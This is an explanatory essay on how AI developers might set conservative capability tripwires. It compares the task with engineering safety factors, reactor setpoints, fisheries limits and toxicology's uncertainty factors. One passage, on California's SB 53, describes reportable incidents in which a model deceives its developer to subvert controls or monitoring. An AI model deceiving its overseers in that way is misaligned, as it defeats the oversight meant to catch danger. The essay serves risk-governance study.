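# Setting conservative tripwire thresholds when the true danger line is unknown

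## What is a tripwire, and what does it mean to know the danger line only from below?

A tripwire is a level of capability or behaviour, set in advance, that triggers safeguards once a system reaches it. In AI governance, the safeguards might be tighter security around a model, limits on who can use it, or a pause in its training. The tripwire exists because of the danger line, the level at which serious harm becomes possible or unacceptably likely. The margin is the distance between the tripwire and the best estimate of the danger line. Engineers choose a similar margin when they decide how much load a part may carry, as do toxicologists when they decide what dose of a chemical to allow.

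In a hypothetical example, capability runs from 0 to 100. Developers have released systems at every level up to 40, and none has caused serious harm. Nobody has tested anything above 40. Experts agree on 70 as their guess for the danger line, but they have little evidence for it.

A developer who puts the tripwire at 50 has a margin of 20 on that guess. If the danger line is at 45, the safeguards start after serious harm has become possible, which is a late trigger. If it is at 95, the safeguards start 45 levels too soon, and the developer and its users bear the burden of safeguards they don't yet need, which is an early trigger. The developer cannot tell whether its trigger is late or early because it knows the danger line only from below. Testing has shown that the line is above 40, but has not found a level that the line is below. The harmless results up to 40 give very little indication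 of how far above 40 the line is.

Developers fix the level early because decisions about safeguards otherwise become ad hoc, as the industry body Frontier Model Forum argued in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Some safeguards also take a long time to prepare. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that setting a limit beforehand also guards against motivated reasoning, which is a hazard when the people judging the risk have a finished model waiting for release.

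### Why the evidence comes from one side

Anyone can observe a harmless level when a company releases a model and people use it without catastrophe. To locate the danger line from above, someone would have to take a system past it and watch the harm happen. An engineer can find a beam's limit by breaking a spare one, but nobody can run that kind of test when the harm is a pandemic.

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper, applies this to the question of whether an AI model could guide an amateur through making a chemical or biological weapon. The ideal experiment would recruit determined, reasonably talented people with no relevant expertise, give them basic equipment and the model, and instruct them to produce and release the weapon. A control group would try without the model. The obvious objection is that participants who succeeded would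 release a real weapon.

So researchers run weaker tests. They can set laboratory tasks that use a harmless stand-in for the dangerous pathogen but pose similar difficulties. They can have a human expert play a future model over chat, to learn where advice helps most. Or they can quiz the model on biology and chemistry, which was the most common approach when Karnofsky wrote.

A model that fails a quiz about pathogens is very probably far from the danger line, because answering the questions is strictly easier than coaching a novice through making a pathogen. But passing doesn't show that a model can coach a novice. As models improve, quizzes and other simple tests stop being reassuring well before they give clear evidence of danger.

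In a second Carnegie paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky proposes "limit evals" for that situation, which are the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. One would have the model guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model could do well in a controlled test like this and still add little to the danger in the world, but developers would have no practical way left to check. Karnofsky thinks they should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act on that assumption.

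Statistics on past catastrophes do not fill the gap either, because they cannot be applied straightforwardly to systems that have never existed before.

The lower bound is also less certain than it looks on the number line. Zero disasters in *n* independent trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of disaster of up to about 3/*n* per trial. A thousand harmless uses of a level-40 system are therefore compatible with a risk of roughly 3 in 1,000 per use, which is enormous if the disaster is a pandemic. The bound also holds only for the conditions under which people observed it. Karnofsky points out that the weapons risk depends partly on society's defences, such as restrictions on access to DNA synthesis. If those defences weaken, the danger line moves down even if the model stays the same.

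### Three uncertainties that the margin must cover

When people argue about margins, they are usually thinking about uncertainty over where the danger line is. Either of two other uncertainties can also use up a margin that looked large enough.

One uncertainty is how capable the system itself is. A test shows what the testers managed to get out of a model, and the model might do more with different prompts, further training or better tools. This difference is called the elicitation gap. Karnofsky's notes give an example from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude 3 Opus did worse than an older model on some experimental tests of biological design, and the company took this as a sign that its testers might have drawn out less than the model could do. Tests can also overstate a model's ability when it has memorised similar problems.

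The other is the overshoot, which is how far the system moves past the tripwire before safeguards work. Developers test at intervals, and both the tests and the safeguards take time. Anthropic's 2023 policy addressed this with tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) and a buffer meant to be sixfold. Slow tests make the overshoot worse. Anthropic (2026) reported that its studies of biological risk took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

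In the example with the tripwire at 50 and the guess of 70, suppose testers get six levels less out of the system than a determined user could. Suppose also that the system gains eight levels between one test and the next, and another four while the developer puts safeguards in place.

| Moment | Level a test shows | Real level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last test below the tripwire | 49 | 55 |
| Next test, which triggers the safeguards | 57 | 63 |
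| Safeguards take effect | 61 | 67 |

The margin was 20. The elicitation gap used up 6 and overshoot used up 11, which leaves 3 to cover any error in the guess that the danger line is at 70. If the line is really at 65, the safeguards come too late even though everybody followed the rule.

A developer can reduce two of these. Better elicitation narrows the gap between the test result and the real level, and more frequent tests and ready-made safeguards cut the overshoot. Uncertainty about the danger line is much harder to reduce, because nobody can run the experiment that would reduce it most.

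### If-then commitments

The idea of tying safeguards to tripwires entered AI policy in late 2023, and Karnofsky's two papers are the clearest statement of it from that period. He helped develop the idea with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and he discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president. Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place and will delay deployment or development until it does.

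His worked example is expert-level advice on weapons. The tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In the notes, this person has a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months, and the chance of success is above 10 percent.

If a model has that ability, the developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer who cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. In practice, this probably means pausing development once there are signs that the tripwire is close.

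Tripwires appealed to people largely because they could agree on the condition while disagreeing about when or whether it would be met. Someone who expected the capability within a year would expect to need real safeguards by then, while someone who thought it would never arrive would expect to do little beyond running the tests.

In the second paper, Karnofsky considers which capabilities deserve a tripwire. He wants a plausible account of how the harm would happen, safeguards hard enough to need advance planning, and a capability that might appear fairly soon and can be described precisely enough to guide the design of limit evals. He also looks for a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. He identified six candidates, including help for state weapons programmes, a dramatic speed-up in finding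 software vulnerabilities, and the automation of AI research itself. He called the result a sketch, and observed that the companies had published their own tripwires without explaining how they chose them.

Karnofsky uses "tripwire capability" to mean the dangerous capability itself, so on the invented scale it would sit at 70, not at 50. Developers can still leave a margin, which he calls a "buffer", by acting when test results suggest that the capability is near instead of waiting until it is clearly present. A test score then triggers the safeguards, and how far below the danger line to set that score is still an open question.

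In September 2024 Karnofsky judged that even the best models were not close to the weapons tripwire. Eight months later Anthropic switched on the safeguards it had planned for such risks. The approach had spread by then, and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts 11 companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic's. But in February 2026 Anthropic loosened its commitments, partly because pre-set capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Models had clearly come near the thresholds, but the company often could not tell whether they had passed them.

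### What a threshold can measure

A threshold can use measures other than capability. The choice of measure affects the margin, because a measure that tracks harm loosely adds its own error to the uncertainty described above.

**Training compute** is the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, and puts stricter duties on their providers. Developers can know this number before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger because better data and algorithms produce the same capability with less compute. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter. An appendix to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares thresholds of 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 operations, which it treats as below, at and above the then-current frontier.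 The lowest threshold is the most cautious but may burden developers needlessly, while models at the 10^25 threshold may already have dangerous capabilities.

**Capability** thresholds describe what a model can do. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" also requires safeguards during development. Capability thresholds are the usual choice in the industry, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds them in nine company policies.

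**Observed behaviour** is something a model has actually done. California's 2025 law SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovery. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists four kinds. Three involve harm that has already happened, so the rule applies to them only after the danger line has been crossed. The fourth works more like a tripwire because it doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. According to the bill analysis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), it covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. However, it triggers only a report and leaves the safeguards to the developer.

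**Risk** thresholds directly limit the probability and severity of harm. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI version might cap the increase in the chance that criminals use a model to cause a stated amount of damage. Risk is what people care about most, but it is the hardest measure to estimate for AI, which has almost no record of failures to compare with aviation's long one. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions.

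In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another scale, perplexity, as the shared metric for industry-wide limits, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and a lower value means better prediction. A week later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive capability threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, thought this amounted to having no limits at all. That seems too harsh on the principle, which is the same as in the if-then commitment. But even with a shared metric, the hard part remains choosing the value of perplexity at which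 safeguards begin, and the evidence for that choice is as one-sided as before.

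## How do engineers decide how far below failure to stay?

Structural engineers also set a limit in advance and stay below it, but their choice is easier because they can usually find out at what load a part fails. Their basic tool is the safety factor, the ratio of the load at which a part fails to the load it is allowed to carry. A cable that snaps at 3 tonnes and is allowed to carry 1 tonne has a safety factor of 3.

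### The 1.5 factor for aircraft

Section 25.303 of the US aviation rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires airliner designers to apply a safety factor of 1.5 to the limit load, the greatest load they expect in service. The section was still in force in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Airworthiness Standards*, the government's continuously updated edition of the rules. The structure must hold 1.5 times the limit load, called the ultimate load, for at least three seconds without failing, according to SKYbrary's *Ultimate Load*, an entry on the matching European rule. A wing with a limit load of 100 tonnes must therefore hold 150, though nobody should fly it above 100.

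*The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, by the NASA engineers Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, traces the origin of the 1.5 factor. In the 1920s the factor was nominally 2.0, and the loads designers had to allow for varied by type of aircraft. The US Air Corps adopted 1.5 in 1930, at first only for loads on the tail, and made it a formal design requirement in 1934. A single factor let the Air Corps hold every aircraft to the same standard. Engineers had also noticed that aircraft whose designs implied a factor of 1.5 were flying safely. That evidence was one-sided too, because it suggested that 1.5 was enough without showing that 1.4 would have been too little.

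The Air Corps adopted the factor of 1.5 before it began using the aluminium alloy that is popularly said to explain it. The stress that breaks that alloy is about 1.5 times the stress that permanently bends it, but the ratios for other materials of the period ran from 1.25 to 1.85.

Zipay and colleagues write that the factor covers accidental loads above the limit, the extra bending they cause, and parts that are within tolerance but thinner than the stress analysis assumed. Overloads are rare but do occur. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 rolled over and fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, with forces of up to five times gravity, and the structure held together long enough for the crew to recover. In 1966 a BOAC Boeing 707 broke up near Gotemba, Japan, after meeting a gust far above its design limit.

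Engineers may not count on the factor to make up for errors in the stress analysis, poor design, misdrilled holes or missing parts. Before applying it, they make a separate statistical allowance for variation in the strength of the metal. If the spare strength happens to save a badly built part, Zipay and colleagues regard that as luck. Their strictness makes sense, because the analyst, the designer and the factory might otherwise each count on the same extra 50 percent to absorb their own errors. Engineers who apply a factor also assume that the part works as designed at the load it is allowed to carry, which was not true of the space shuttle Challenger's O-ring seals.

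Spacecraft commonly use a safety factor of 1.4. That number came from a study meant to save weight on the booster of the X-20, a planned military spaceplane. The engineers paired it with a separate factor of 1.1 against permanent bending, and intended the pair for that booster only. Later NASA programmes kept the 1.4 but accepted a factor of 1.0 against permanent bending. They compensated for the thinner margin in other ways, for example by updating the flight software on launch day to control the loads during ascent.

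The weight saving was modest. Zipay and colleagues estimate that lowering an aircraft's factor of safety from 1.5 to 1.4 reduces its structural weight by about 4 percent, and that lowering it to 1.25 instead reduces the weight by 10.5 percent.

Another factor, 2.0, spread with less justification. Several projects had used it for particular parts that they did not test, and engineers on the shuttle and the space station came to treat it as general permission to skip testing. Skylab's untested launch shroud had a factor of 3.0, and NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center recommended 2.6 for untested structures. So engineers have sometimes accepted a larger factor, typically between 2 and 3, in place of a test. But the requirements for Constellation, a later NASA programme, stated that no factor removes the need for testing, and called for a decision in each case. Zipay and colleagues agree. A high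 factor can't make a design safe if its engineers have misunderstood how the load travels through it.

### One factor, different chances of failure

A part fails when the load on it exceeds its strength. Strength varies from part to part and load varies from flight to flight, so engineers can't calculate the chance of failure from a safety factor alone.

Suppose that strength and load vary independently and that each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Strength minus load then follows a normal distribution as well. Its mean is the difference between the two means, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. The reliability index, β, is the number of standard deviations between that mean and zero, where failure begins:

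β = (μ_R − μ_L) / √(σ_R² + σ_L²)

Here μ_R and σ_R are the mean and standard deviation of strength (R for resistance), and μ_L and σ_L are those of load. The chance of failure is Φ(−β), the share of a normal distribution that lies more than β standard deviations below its mean.

If the mean strength is 150 and the mean load is 100, with standard deviations of 15 and 10, then β is 50/√325, or 2.77, and the chance of failure is about 0.3 percent. Doubling both standard deviations halves β and raises the chance of failure to about 8 percent, although the safety factor is still 1.5. To get back to 0.3 percent, the engineer would have to raise the mean strength to 200.

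| Mean strength | Mean load | Standard deviations | Safety factor | β | Chance of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 100 | 15 and 10 | 1.5 | 2.77 | 0.3% |
| 150 | 100 | 30 and 20 | 1.5 | 1.39 | 8% |
| 200 | 100 | 30 and 20 | 2.0 | 2.77 | 0.3% |

The definition of the allowed load, or limit load, matters as much as the safety factor. A simplified calculation by Zipay and colleagues assumes that loads follow a normal distribution and that every part breaks at exactly the ultimate load. If the designer sets the limit load at two standard deviations, a factor of 1.5 puts failure at three, and about 1 load event in 740 breaks the part. Setting the limit load at three standard deviations puts failure at 4.5 and lowers the risk about 400-fold, to about 1 in 290,000. Under this stricter definition, reducing the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 makes failure about four times as likely,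 a large increase in risk for a 4 percent weight saving.

### Should probabilities replace factors?

Results like these have led some engineers to want to drop the safety factor and design directly to a probability of failure. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues for this replacement on the grounds that load and strength both vary, so their ratio varies too, and no single value of it has any engineering significance.

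Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, observe that this replacement is well under way, but argue that engineers need both. Probabilistic risk assessment is good for setting priorities and judging how much a safety measure helps, but most applications involve too much uncertainty for it to produce an objective probability of failure. Doorn and Hansson consider safety factors indispensable against dangers whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate.

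When failures are rare, their calculated probability depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distributions. If mean strength is 200 and mean load is 100, with standard deviations of 20 and 10, normal distributions give a chance of failure of about 1 in 260,000. Lognormal distributions, in which the logarithm of each quantity follows the bell curve, give about 1 in 2.2 million with the same means and deviations. The two shapes look much alike in ordinary data. To tell which was right, an engineer would need a long record of extreme loads and weak parts, and a new kind of structure has no such record.

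Human error is a bigger problem. The structural engineers Thorburn and MacArthur held that gross error in design or construction is the greatest risk to the public, and that too much attention to the exact values of factors obscures this risk. Suppose that, in the example just given, one structure in 1,000 contains a mistake that halves its strength. That structure's strength would equal the mean load, so it would have an even chance of failing. Such mistakes would add a risk of 1 in 2,000, over a hundred times the calculated risk, which does not account for them.

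A bigger factor would help against that particular mistake. With a mean strength of 300, even the half-strength structure would have a factor of 1.5. Factors also cover unforeseen failures in this sense, because spare strength helps against any surprise that adds load or reduces strength, whether or not anyone thought of it. It doesn't help against other kinds of surprise, such as a missing part that everything else depends on. This is compatible with Zipay and colleagues' view that the factor is not there for mistakes, since an engineer who plans to use spare strength for known errors no longer has it for unknown ones. There will always be some unknown ones because designers can't predict every future use and misuse of a product, as Hansson (2006) points out in *Safe Design*.

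Engineers who work with probabilities still have to use judgement. *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design* warns that two building codes with about equal justification can imply costs of failure that differ by several orders of magnitude.

Engineers have settled on combining methods. In *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, Larsen and Raju describe a method in which engineers still multiply by factors, but calibrate them with intensive studies of how loads and strengths vary. In *Reliability based structural design*, Vrouwenvelder notes that although reliability theory should in principle handle every uncertainty, engineers still add other protections such as robustness, the requirement that one local failure should not bring down the whole structure.

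### How engineers set a reactor trip

Designers use a safety factor to decide how strong to make something, whereas setting a tripwire means choosing a reading at which somebody or something acts. The closest match in engineering is the trip setpoint of a nuclear reactor, the instrument reading at which automatic equipment shuts the reactor down. Engineers find it by starting at the point of danger and working backwards.

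Engineers start from the safety limit. US rules (eCFR section 50.36, *Technical specifications*) define it as a limit on an important variable, such as pressure in the cooling system, set to protect the physical barriers that guard against an uncontrolled release of radioactivity. If the reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut it down and may not restart it without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

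The pressure may keep rising during a shutdown, so the same rule requires a setting at which automatic action will correct the problem before the variable exceeds the safety limit. Analysts model the accidents in advance, assuming that protection starts at a chosen value called the analytical limit. The gap between the analytical limit and the safety limit has to cover any further rise after protection starts.

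Engineers next allow for instrument error. A gauge that reads 3 units low will trip the reactor 3 units late, so the setpoint must lie below the analytical limit by at least the expected error. NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) endorses an industry standard for sizing that allowance, the International Society of Automation's *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2018, reaffirmed 2025). Under the standard, engineers must set a bound for each random error and have 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of errors fall within it. The confidence level allows for the chance that their sample was misleading.

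This requires a fair amount of data. An engineer who assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution needs 59 readings before the largest error can serve as a one-sided bound, because 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times is just under 0.05. If there is too little data for a statistical estimate, the standard calls for a bounding value with a written justification.

Then the engineers combine the errors. In an invented example, the safety limit is 120, the variable rises by 2 after the trip, and the instrument has three independent errors with bounds of 3, 2 and 2. The engineers can take the root sum of squares, √(3² + 2² + 2²) ≈ 4.1, or add the errors to get 7.

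| Step | Root sum of squares | Simple addition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety limit | 120 | 120 |
| Rise after the trip | −2 | −2 |
| Analytical limit | 118 | 118 |
| Allowance for instrument error | −4.1 | −7 |
| Setpoint | 113.9 | 111 |

The root sum of squares gives a smaller allowance because independent errors rarely all reach their worst values in the same direction at once. If each bound covers 95 percent of a normally distributed error, the combined allowance of 4.1 also covers 95 percent, while an allowance of 7 covers about 99.9 percent. But if the plant normally runs at 110, the larger allowance puts the setpoint at 111, which leaves only 1 unit for harmless fluctuations, and the reactor will keep shutting down unnecessarily.

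The smaller allowance is valid only if the errors are random and independent. If heat causes both of the 2-unit errors, they will occur together, and the engineers should add them to make 4 before combining them with the 3. That gives an allowance of 5 and a setpoint of 113. The engineers must also add any bias, which is an error that always goes in the same direction. The elicitation gap in AI testing is a bias because it always makes a model look weaker than it is. Under the reactor engineers' rules, a developer would have to subtract the full gap.

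Engineers have argued over similar points. The NRC gives the example of an instrument whose maker specifies a drift of up to 0.25 percent every six months, in a plant that recalibrates it every 24 months. The total drift could reach 1 percent if it always goes one way, but the root sum of squares is only 0.5 percent if each six-month drift is independent of the last.

Engineers also have to maintain the margin. Older plants often had limits that were not based on a consistent analysis, and when operators set up formal programmes, they found that their calibration procedures conflicted with their engineers' calculations. Technicians now compare the setpoint they find at each test with a band around its expected value, and they must evaluate the instrument at once if the setpoint is above or below the band. A cautious engineer uses a large estimate of error to calculate the setpoint but keeps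 this band narrow, so that a fault shows up early.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor rules, which its chairman said would remove "unnecessary conservatism". Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) summarised 17 main provisions, none of which would change how operators choose setpoints.

### A margin that grows with uncertainty

Fisheries scientists use a formula that widens the margin as their measurements become less certain. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises governments on how much fish to catch in the north-east Atlantic. Its danger line is B_lim, which ICES's *Advice on fishing opportunities* (2022) defines as the amount of spawning fish below which there is a high risk that too few young fish will join the stock.

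Nobody can count the fish, so a stock that looks safe may already be below the limit. ICES therefore sets a higher, precautionary level, B_pa. The formula comes from the technical guidelines of ICES (2017), and Magnusson, in *Bpa*, gives it in the documentation for a software tool:

B_pa = B_lim × exp(1.645σ)

σ is the standard error of the logarithm of the estimated stock. The 1.645 is there because 95 percent of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.645 standard deviations above its mean. If the estimate is at or above B_pa, scientists can be at least 95 percent sure that the real stock is above B_lim. With σ at 0.2, B_pa is about 1.4 times B_lim. With σ at 0.4, it is about 1.9 times.

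When a fish stock falls below a trigger level, ICES advises cutting fishing pressure in proportion to the shortfall. It normally sets the trigger at B_pa when it lacks the data to do better. Suppose B_lim is 100,000 tonnes and the trigger is 139,000. If the stock is estimated at 120,000 tonnes, ICES would advise fishing at 86 percent of the normal rate. A false alarm near the trigger therefore costs fishers much less than a complete closure would. ICES advises a catch of zero if the stock would not recover to B_lim within the forecast period even without fishing.

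However, σ measures only the uncertainty about the size of the stock. The formula takes B_lim as given, and B_lim is hard to estimate. An ICES workshop in 2022 pointed this out and simulated 68 stocks to see what happens when scientists are wrong about how the number of young fish depends on the size of the stock. ICES found its own rule the least robust of the generic approaches tested, with the lowest long-term catches and the highest risk of falling below the limits, and named low values of B_lim as one of the causes. According to *Workshop on ICES reference points (WKREF2)* by Lordan, Orio and colleagues (2022), participants in a follow-up workshop wanted more testing of the simulations and reached no consensus on a replacement.

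In 1998, ICES defined B_lim as the level below which reproduction suffers "or the dynamics of the stock are unknown", according to its *WKREF1* (2022). Under that definition, if nobody has seen a stock below a certain size, the limit should be set at that size. This allowed for more ignorance about the limit than the definition ICES was using a few years later, which mentions only the risk to reproduction.

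### A failure point to measure from

In all of these cases, someone has measured or modelled the failure point before anyone chooses the margin. Aircraft makers run static tests on structures up to the ultimate load and can continue until the structure breaks. They also have to check their load calculations against flight measurements unless they can show that the calculations are reliable. Reactor engineers derive their limits from models of accidents. In fisheries, heavy fishing has in effect been an unplanned test, driving some stocks low enough to show that fewer young fish follow.

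Buildings are a partial exception. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* points out that most structures never collapse, so engineers generally don't know how much reserve strength a structure has. The evidence from a finished building is therefore as one-sided as it is for AI. But engineers can break samples of the steel and concrete, and some buildings fall down. Galambos, a professor of civil engineering, says safety factors evolved through both successful and unsuccessful performance.

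In the AI example from the previous section, the reactor method would subtract an overshoot of up to 12 levels and an elicitation gap of 6 from the danger line at 70, giving a setpoint of 52. But the method treats 70 as an established safety limit when it is only a guess, and the calculation would not reveal whether that guess was wrong. Toxicologists are in a position closer to the developer's. Sometimes they know only a dose that did no harm, and they divide it by uncertainty factors to allow for what they don't know.

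## How does toxicology get a safe dose from doses that did no harm?

Toxicologists have to decide how much of a chemical people can safely take in, but they can't feed volunteers rising doses until someone falls ill. They usually work from animal experiments in which some doses did no visible harm. Of the established ways to set a limit, theirs is closest to placing a tripwire when the danger line is known to lie above some level.

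The no-observed-adverse-effect level, or NOAEL, is the highest tested dose at which researchers find no significant increase in harm. The lowest-observed-adverse-effect level, or LOAEL, is the lowest tested dose at which they do find harm. The limit for people is the reference dose. According to EPA's *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993), a background paper from the US Environmental Protection Agency, it is an estimate of the daily dose that people, including sensitive groups, can take for a lifetime without appreciable risk. The estimate may be off by a factor of ten or so. The formula is:

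reference dose = NOAEL / (product of the uncertainty factors)

Suppose rats eat 5 mg of a chemical per kilogram of body weight every day for most of their lives and show no harm. Toxicologists divide by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. The reference dose is 5/(10 × 10), or 0.05 mg/kg/day, which is 3.5 mg a day for a 70 kg adult.

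In a harder example from EPA, rats in an imaginary 90-day study receive 1, 5 or 25 mg/kg/day. The lowest dose has no effect. At 5, the rats gain 2 percent less weight and their liver enzymes rise, but the toxicologists don't count these changes as harm. At 25, the rats gain 20 percent less weight and develop enlarged, fatty livers. The NOAEL is therefore 5 and the LOAEL is 25. The toxicologists divide by a third factor of 10 because 90 days is much shorter than a lifetime. They then reduce the total divisor from 1,000 to 800 because the study used unusually large groups of 250 animals. The reference dose is 5/800, or about 0.006 mg/kg/day.

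If 25 had been the lowest dose in the study, there would have been no NOAEL. The toxicologists would have added a fourth factor of 10 and divided 25 by 8,000, which gives 0.003, half the earlier limit for the same chemical. EPA sees an extra factor for incomplete data partly as an incentive for others to produce the data. The limit also depends on what counts as harm. If the toxicologists had counted the enzyme changes at 5 as harm, the NOAEL would have been 1 and the limit a fifth as high.

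The study places the rats' danger line somewhere between 5 and 25. No one has established such a range for AI. A dose that is harmless to rats may still harm a person, so the study gives no direct bound for people, and the factors have to account for the difference between species.

### Where the factor of 100 came from

In 1954 Lehman and Fitzhugh, of the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed dividing the dose that did no harm in animals by 100. The number was arbitrary, but it was meant to cover differences between animals and people, differences among people, and the chance that chemicals in food might strengthen one another's effects. In 1957 an expert committee of the UN's food and health agencies endorsed the factor of 100 and expanded what it was meant to cover to include human illnesses and the difficulty of estimating how much people eat. Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013)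 trace this history in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*.

By the early 1980s regulators explained the factor of 100 as 10 for differences between species multiplied by 10 for differences among humans. They no longer counted on it to cover mixtures. A UN meeting on pesticide residues had argued in 1981 that the possible interactions were unlimited and data on them scarce. The factor stayed at 100 even though its official purpose had narrowed, and some people still assumed that it covered mixtures.

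Regulators also added factors for weaknesses in the data. EPA's *A Review of the Reference Dose and Reference Concentration Processes* (2002) describes five factors in all.

| Gap in knowledge | Usual factor | Reason for the factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Animals to people | 10 | People may be more sensitive than the test species |
| Human variation | 10 | Some people are more sensitive than the average |
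| Short study | 10 | Over a lifetime, lower doses may do harm |
| No NOAEL | 10 | Even the lowest tested dose did harm |
| Thin data | 3 or 10 | One or both of two key studies, on prenatal harm and on reproduction, are missing |

Five factors of 10 would multiply to 100,000. EPA's review panel called that inappropriate and recommended a ceiling of 3,000 on the product. The 1993 example without a NOAEL, which divides by 8,000, would exceed that ceiling. The panel also advised against setting any reference dose that needs the full factor of 10 in four or more areas, because there are then probably too few data to set one. Toxicologists accept a larger margin in place of knowledge only up to a point, beyond which they want more studies.

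In 1993 the toxicologist Andrew Renwick proposed splitting each of the two original tenfold factors into 4.0 for toxicokinetics (how the body absorbs, breaks down and excretes a chemical) and 2.5 for toxicodynamics (how strongly the tissues react to the amount that reaches them). The International Programme on Chemical Safety (IPCS), a UN body, adopted the scheme in 1994 but split the factor for human variation into two factors of 3.16.

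The split lets toxicologists replace part of a default with a measurement. If the same dose produces twice as high a concentration in human blood as in rat blood, the 4.0 becomes 2 and the total falls from 100 to 50. If the human concentration is eight times as high, the total instead rises to 200.

Renwick based the new numbers on thin evidence. For human differences in toxicokinetics, he used data on one artificial sweetener and six drugs. He conceded that his data would support a factor of 10 just for the toxicokinetic difference between species. But he kept the total at 100 so that the scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants", as Martin and colleagues quote him.

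### How much of the factor is margin?

Part of the factor of 10 for species corrects for a known difference. Small animals process most chemicals faster for their weight, so they tolerate larger doses per kilogram. EPA's corrections for body size are about 7 for mice and 4 for rats. That leaves a factor of only about 1.4 from a mouse study, or 2.5 from a rat study, to cover the possibility that people are unusually sensitive to the chemical. The body-size correction is like the correction for a reactor instrument's bias, so the true margin is much smaller than 10.

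*The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using Human Cells* (2021) defends the factors against the charge that they are arbitrary and draws a similar distinction. It treats only two of EPA's five factors, those for human variation and for a missing NOAEL, as reducing the projected risk. The other three convert the results of one kind of study into those of another.

Martin and colleagues collected comparisons between species, including one in which researchers compared the dose of 61 cancer drugs that kills a tenth of the animals with the highest dose that patients can tolerate. The animal dose was more than 10 times the human dose for 37 percent of the drugs in mice, 19 percent in rats and 3 percent in dogs. Cancer drugs are a poor sample of chemicals in general because they attack dividing cells and the patients are already ill, but sensitivity to other chemicals also varies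 widely between species. The dose of one dioxin that kills half the animals differs by a factor of up to 10,000 between hamsters and guinea pigs.

The factor for human variation has better support. EPA's panel found that 10 is enough in most cases, including for children and the elderly, though genetic differences can sometimes make it too small. The factor of 10 for a missing NOAEL is often larger than needed. In many studies with both values, the LOAEL was about three times the NOAEL, and in a few it was as much as 10 times.

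### Why "no effect seen" is weak evidence

If a dose harms a share *p* of animals, the chance that *n* animals all escape is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate of harm still compatible with seeing none, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, the rule that gave the risk from a thousand harmless uses of an AI system.

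| Animals, none harmed | Highest compatible rate of harm |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

Martin and colleagues report that scientists generally regard an added risk of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million as negligible, though no law sets such a figure for effects other than cancer. Detecting a risk that small could take 300,000 rats, but a typical long-term study has about 50 per group. This leaves a gap of several orders of magnitude between the risk researchers can observe and the risk regulators would accept.

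A NOAEL can be weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because some animals may have been harmed at that dose. The definition requires only that any increase in harm over an untreated group is not statistically significant. If no untreated animals fall ill, a result of 4 sick animals out of 50 falls just short of significance at the usual 5 percent level, as does 3 out of 10. According to EPA, most long-term studies cannot detect an effect smaller than around 10 percent, and Martin and colleagues cite NOAELs with effects as large as 25 percent.

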